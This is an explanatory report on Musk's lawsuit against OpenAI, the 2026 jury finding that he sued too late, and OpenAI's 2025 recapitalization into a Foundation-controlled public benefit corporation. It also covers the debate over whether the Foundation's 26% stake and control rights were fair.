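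In August 2025 Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Musk's racketeering claims but let OpenAI pursue its countersuit over the bid, according to Swift (2025), in *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition*. OpenAI argued in the countersuit that the bid was a sham, and that publicizing it was unfair competition and had interfered with OpenAI's business relationships. Later that month a magistrate judge ruled that OpenAI had to wait before demanding more documents about the bid, including any about the role of Meta and Mark Zuckerberg. In September OpenAI had to give Musk its planning documents for the restructuring, despite its objection that they could influence a future bid by him, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*.

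OpenAI asked the judge to decide the case without a trial, but she refused in January 2026, after saying there was "plenty of evidence" to put before a jury.

### The trial and the verdict

The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026. Musk wanted the court to undo the conversion and remove Altman from OpenAI's board. Press reports put the damages he sought at either $134 billion or more than $180 billion, and he had asked that any award go to OpenAI's charity.

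On 30 April, the last day of Musk's testimony, his lawyers accidentally opened the door to evidence about the $97.4 billion bid by failing to object to a document during cross-examination. Gonzalez Rogers paused the trial to question the lawyers, according to *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026). The evidence could have hurt Musk badly because he was presenting himself as a donor protecting a charity, and the bid would let OpenAI present him as a rival who had tried to buy it.

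After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge made the final decision. She accepted the jurors' finding the same day, 18 May, and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely, Fortune (2026) reported. Musk's claim that Microsoft had helped with the breach failed for the same reason.

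OpenAI argued that Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations because any harm to him had happened before the cutoff dates. The American Bazaar listed those dates for the three claims as 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021. The first two fall exactly three and two years before Musk filed his federal suit, and the third falls three years before he amended it to add Microsoft.

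Musk dated the breach later, to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said had led OpenAI to abandon the capped-profit structure. The judge had let the jury decide between the two timelines, according to the Daily Journal. The jury found that Musk had known as early as 2021 of the conduct he complained about, Capital Brief reported. OpenAI's position in April 2025 that the caps were still in place also weakened his case for the 2023 date.

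The recapitalization took place in October 2025, well after Musk had sued. But the trial was about when the defendants had made and broken promises to him, and OpenAI had announced its first for-profit company in March 2019. The evidence that Musk knew about that company and did not object suggested that he had never made nonprofit status a condition of his gifts, and that if he had, he should have sued years earlier.

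The jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form (The Decoder, 2026). They did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust or whether anyone had breached it. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, overstated the verdict when he said the jury had found that Musk's stories were not facts, and so did Musk when he said the only remaining question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. The finding about what Musk knew, and when, also did not settle what the attorneys general, who had set their own terms for the restructuring, could do to enforce the charity's purpose.

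Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Press reports from May 2026 mention the announcement but no filing. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal would be difficult and told the court there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding. Appeals courts rarely overturn a trial court's findings of fact. Even if Musk won the appeal, he would have shown only that he sued in time, and would still have to prove that the trust existed.

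## May 2025 onward: nonprofit control and the 26% stake

Musk's lawsuit did not stop the restructuring, and he eventually lost the case because he had sued too late. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had far more effect. By October 2025 they had turned a plan to end the charity's control of OpenAI into one that kept some of that control. The charity gave up its claim on profits above the investors' caps and received 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion.

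### The December 2024 plan and the May reversal

OpenAI published its first plan on 27 December 2024. The business would become a PBC with ordinary shares and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business." The nonprofit would get shares in the PBC, at a valuation set by independent financial advisers, and would hire its own staff for charitable work.

OpenAI (2024) justified the plan by its need for capital. In 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI. Large companies were now investing hundreds of billions in AI, and investors at that scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness." OpenAI also complained, correctly, that its board could not directly consider the interests of the people who would finance the mission, but the founders had designed the structure to put those interests second.

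Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written by lawyers and former employees, warned the attorneys general in April 2025 that the plan would take away their power to protect OpenAI's charitable purpose. It argued that directors would only have to balance the mission against profit, instead of putting the mission first, and that the attorneys general could not sue over that balance. The nonprofit would have been a minority shareholder with no other power over the company, which would have left little for charity regulators to oversee.

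On 5 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It said it made this decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. Levine wrote a column about the announcement the next day.

Much of the December plan survived. The business would still become a PBC and drop its profit caps. Altman told employees that this was "not a sale", only a move to a simpler structure in which everyone has stock. He now thought OpenAI might eventually need trillions of dollars.

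The announcement did not explain what control would mean. Wiblin, whose analysis Mowshowitz reprinted in *OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control*, suspected it would amount to special voting shares. A shareholder with enough votes can replace the directors but cannot directly decide whether the company releases a model or licenses it to others. The old nonprofit could make those decisions itself. Investors in a PBC could also sue its directors for neglecting their returns. Wiblin recalled that Brockman had said in 2019 that OpenAI's founders decided against a PBC because they wanted to write their own rules and give the nonprofit full control.

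Wiblin also noticed that a large SoftBank investment would apparently go ahead under the new plan. SoftBank seemed to require only that OpenAI remove the caps and give it shares in a PBC. If so, at least one big investor cared more about the caps than about the charity's board, or expected the board to be harmless.

The Financial Times reported in February 2025, a week after Musk's bid, that OpenAI was also considering special voting rights as a defense against a hostile takeover. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) concludes from this report that if most of the nonprofit's directors are loyal to the company, their power over the company's board mainly protects them from big shareholders such as Microsoft.

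Mowshowitz saw some good in that protection, because executives who wanted to do the right thing could resist their investors, knowing that the nonprofit would back them. But he did not expect the nonprofit's board to restrain Altman if Altman himself was reckless.

### How the attorneys general got their terms

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024, after reports that OpenAI planned to convert. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's May reversal followed "engagement and prompting" from both attorneys general.

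The attorneys general could influence the restructuring without winning a lawsuit. OpenAI needed them not to object, because they had the clearest right to sue a charity and might take it to court if it went ahead anyway. Its October 2024 investors had also set a two-year deadline, so a long delay would have hurt OpenAI much more than the two states.

Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and co-wrote the Not For Private Gain statement, says public pressure gave the attorneys general the confidence to take on a rich opponent. He helped organize that pressure, so he is not neutral, but OpenAI also mentioned civic leaders when it explained its reversal.

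Under the first term of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI will keep the headquarters of both the charity and the company in California. Bonta's office and OpenAI signed the agreement on 27 October 2025. Jennings issued her statement of no objection the next day, and OpenAI completed the recapitalization. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became OpenAI Group PBC.

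### Appointing directors and halting releases

The Foundation controls the company through special shares called Class N. These give its board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them at any time. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or, with narrow exceptions, issue other shares that can vote on directors.

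Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but they cannot choose the replacements, and they can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. At the time of the recapitalization, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the company, and employees and other investors held 47%. If the rule requires two-thirds of all shares, removing a director the Foundation wanted to keep would take the votes of Microsoft and the holders of more than four-fifths of that 47%.

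The agreement requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues, so they cannot use profit to justify approving a dangerous model. On everything else, they balance interests as directors of any PBC do. Not For Private Gain calls the safety rule a critical requirement but says it unfortunately does not explicitly cover other conflicts between profit and mission, such as lobbying.

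The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee had these powers before the recapitalization. Its chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. A September 2024 board resolution describes the committee's powers in more detail, but OpenAI had not published it by November 2025. The company's charter does not define "safety and security", so the committee could read the term broadly or treat most decisions as ordinary business, depending on how assertive it is.

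The attorneys general can now sue OpenAI for breaking specific promises as well as for breaches of the directors' general duties. They also get regular meetings with the Foundation's directors and the company's executives. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to weaker Class N rights. Bonta could use that time to look for a reason to stop it, but he has no veto, because the agreement lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up its Class N shares.

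The table compares the three arrangements, mostly as Not For Private Gain describes them.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission outranks profit | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's power | Manages the company | Votes as a minority shareholder | Appoints directors and can halt releases |
| AGI, once built | Nonprofit governs it | No special role for the nonprofit | Company can sell it, subject to the safety committee |
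| Nonprofit's financial claim | All profits above the caps | Shares, reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, about $130 billion, and a warrant |

The nonprofit's biggest loss was over AGI. Microsoft's license used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell the technology. Microsoft's rights now include AGI and run to 2032. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods ends in 2030 or when AGI is verified, whichever comes first, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft.

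Whitmer called the loss of AGI "poignant." In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast recorded a week after the recapitalization, he said the deal was certainly better than the December plan, harder to call great compared with the old structure, and easy to call bad compared with what OpenAI should have been.

The middle comparison is difficult because the nonprofit's old powers were broad but hard to use. In November 2023 the board used the broadest of them and lost. A narrower power to delay one model might be easier to use, since the staff wouldn't have to accept a new chief executive. But a delay could still cost the company billions of dollars, and Whitmer worried that four part-time directors with no permanent staff would not withstand that pressure.

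Robert Weissman of Public Citizen was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board did try to exert control when it dismissed Altman, though it cited his lack of candor as the reason, and most of the directors who voted for the dismissal were gone within days.

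### Was 26% enough?

The Foundation's 26% stake, worth $130 billion, was much better than the $30 billion that the press had reported in January 2025. That $30 billion would have been 19% of OpenAI at its October 2024 valuation, or 9% at the valuation it was discussing with investors in January. Starting from 19%, about $65 billion of the $100 billion increase came from the rise in the company's value. Starting from 9%, only about $14 billion did, and most of the increase came from the larger share.

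The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to get more shares later. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation gets these shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, and it gets more of them the further the price is above that level. To reach that level, the price would have to grow by nearly 17% a year. If the company issued no new shares, it would then be worth more than $5 trillion.

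The warrant, like the old claim on profits above the caps, is valuable only if OpenAI does extremely well. It could return some of the upside the nonprofit gave up, but OpenAI has said only that the additional equity would be "significant."

Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant will tempt the Foundation to favor speed over caution, and that this could bias the safety committee. OpenAI says the number of shares depends on the price at the end of the 15 years, which makes the danger somewhat smaller, because the Foundation gains nothing from reaching the target early. It still gains from a high price in 2040, as do all the other shareholders.

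Mowshowitz thinks the exchange was theft. He argues that the nonprofit had held the bulk of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion and ended up with about a quarter. If the bulk means two-thirds, the nonprofit lost about $200 billion, not counting the warrant or the control it gave up.

Levine estimates that the caps limited investors to roughly $272 billion in total. If so, at least $228 billion of a company worth $500 billion belonged to the nonprofit, nearly $100 billion more than the shares it received. This is a minimum because in many futures OpenAI would earn too little for investors to reach their caps. If the caps were higher, as Mowshowitz thinks, the minimum would be lower. With caps of $370 billion, it would equal the nonprofit's $130 billion stake.

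OpenAI would answer that the $500 billion valuation is a product of the restructuring. Investors were valuing a company that had already promised to drop its caps, and a company that kept them might have raised less and been worth less. Mowshowitz accepts part of this. In May 2025 he wrote that the old structure made OpenAI "far less investable" and that he could accept ordinary shares as a compromise, as long as the nonprofit got a fair price and real control.

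OpenAI's need for capital explains why it wanted ordinary shares, but not why the nonprofit should get 26% of them rather than 45%. A larger nonprofit stake would have come mainly from the holdings of Microsoft, employees and earlier investors, whose money OpenAI already had.

The best evidence that the 26% stake was fair is that people with access to the figures accepted it. Independent advisers counseled the Foundation's board, and both attorneys general reviewed the terms. California's agreement depends on the deal being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, and on OpenAI having supplied accurate information. Outsiders could not repeat the calculation when the deal closed, because OpenAI had not disclosed the current caps or the size of the warrant.

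At the end of 2025, the Foundation held about $140.2 billion of equity in the company and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares. The figures come from its first tax filing since the recapitalization, as reported in a New York Times article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The rights are presumably the warrant. If so, they add about a fifth to the value of the stake, far too little to close the gap that Mowshowitz sees.

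The total of $167 billion made the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. The total has almost certainly grown in 2026 with OpenAI's valuation, although the Foundation's percentage stake shrinks whenever the company issues new shares to others.

The Foundation had given away little of this wealth by the end of 2025. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations that year. It had owned its new shares for only two months, and they were not easy to sell. Taylor's *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for technical work on "AI resilience" (reducing the risks of AI), but gave no timetable.

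### The Foundation's powers in 2026

After the recapitalization, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Kolter was the exception. So three of the four members of the safety committee that Whitmer described were also directors of the company they oversaw. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance."

Not For Private Gain objects that directors loyal mainly to the company will never use the Foundation's power to fire them, because they would be firing themselves. The attorneys general required annual training on the directors' separate duties and required a second director to leave the company's board within a year, by late October 2026. In June 2026, OpenAI's page on its structure still described that departure as a future step.

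In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). The committee has the power to force such a decision, but managers can also hold back a model on their own, so the decision alone is weak evidence that the Foundation used its control. It does show that OpenAI could delay an important product for safety without a crisis like the one that followed Altman's dismissal.

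Bonta's office confirmed that it was still investigating OpenAI, according to Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, an opinion article written with Orson Aguilar. Both belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 organizations. By July 2026 OpenAI had filed its first papers to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that could reach $1 trillion. The coalition asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI explain to investors what a charity's control might cost them.

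Bracy points out that the Foundation's Class N shares are separate from its 26% stake. The Foundation could sell the whole stake and still appoint the company's board, which would leave investors under the control of a charity that no longer shared their interest in the share price. A sale would weaken that control somewhat, because the Foundation would lose the votes that now make it hard for other shareholders to remove directors. But it would also reduce a conflict of interest, because nearly all the Foundation's wealth is now in OpenAI shares and its safety committee risks making the charity poorer if it halts a model.
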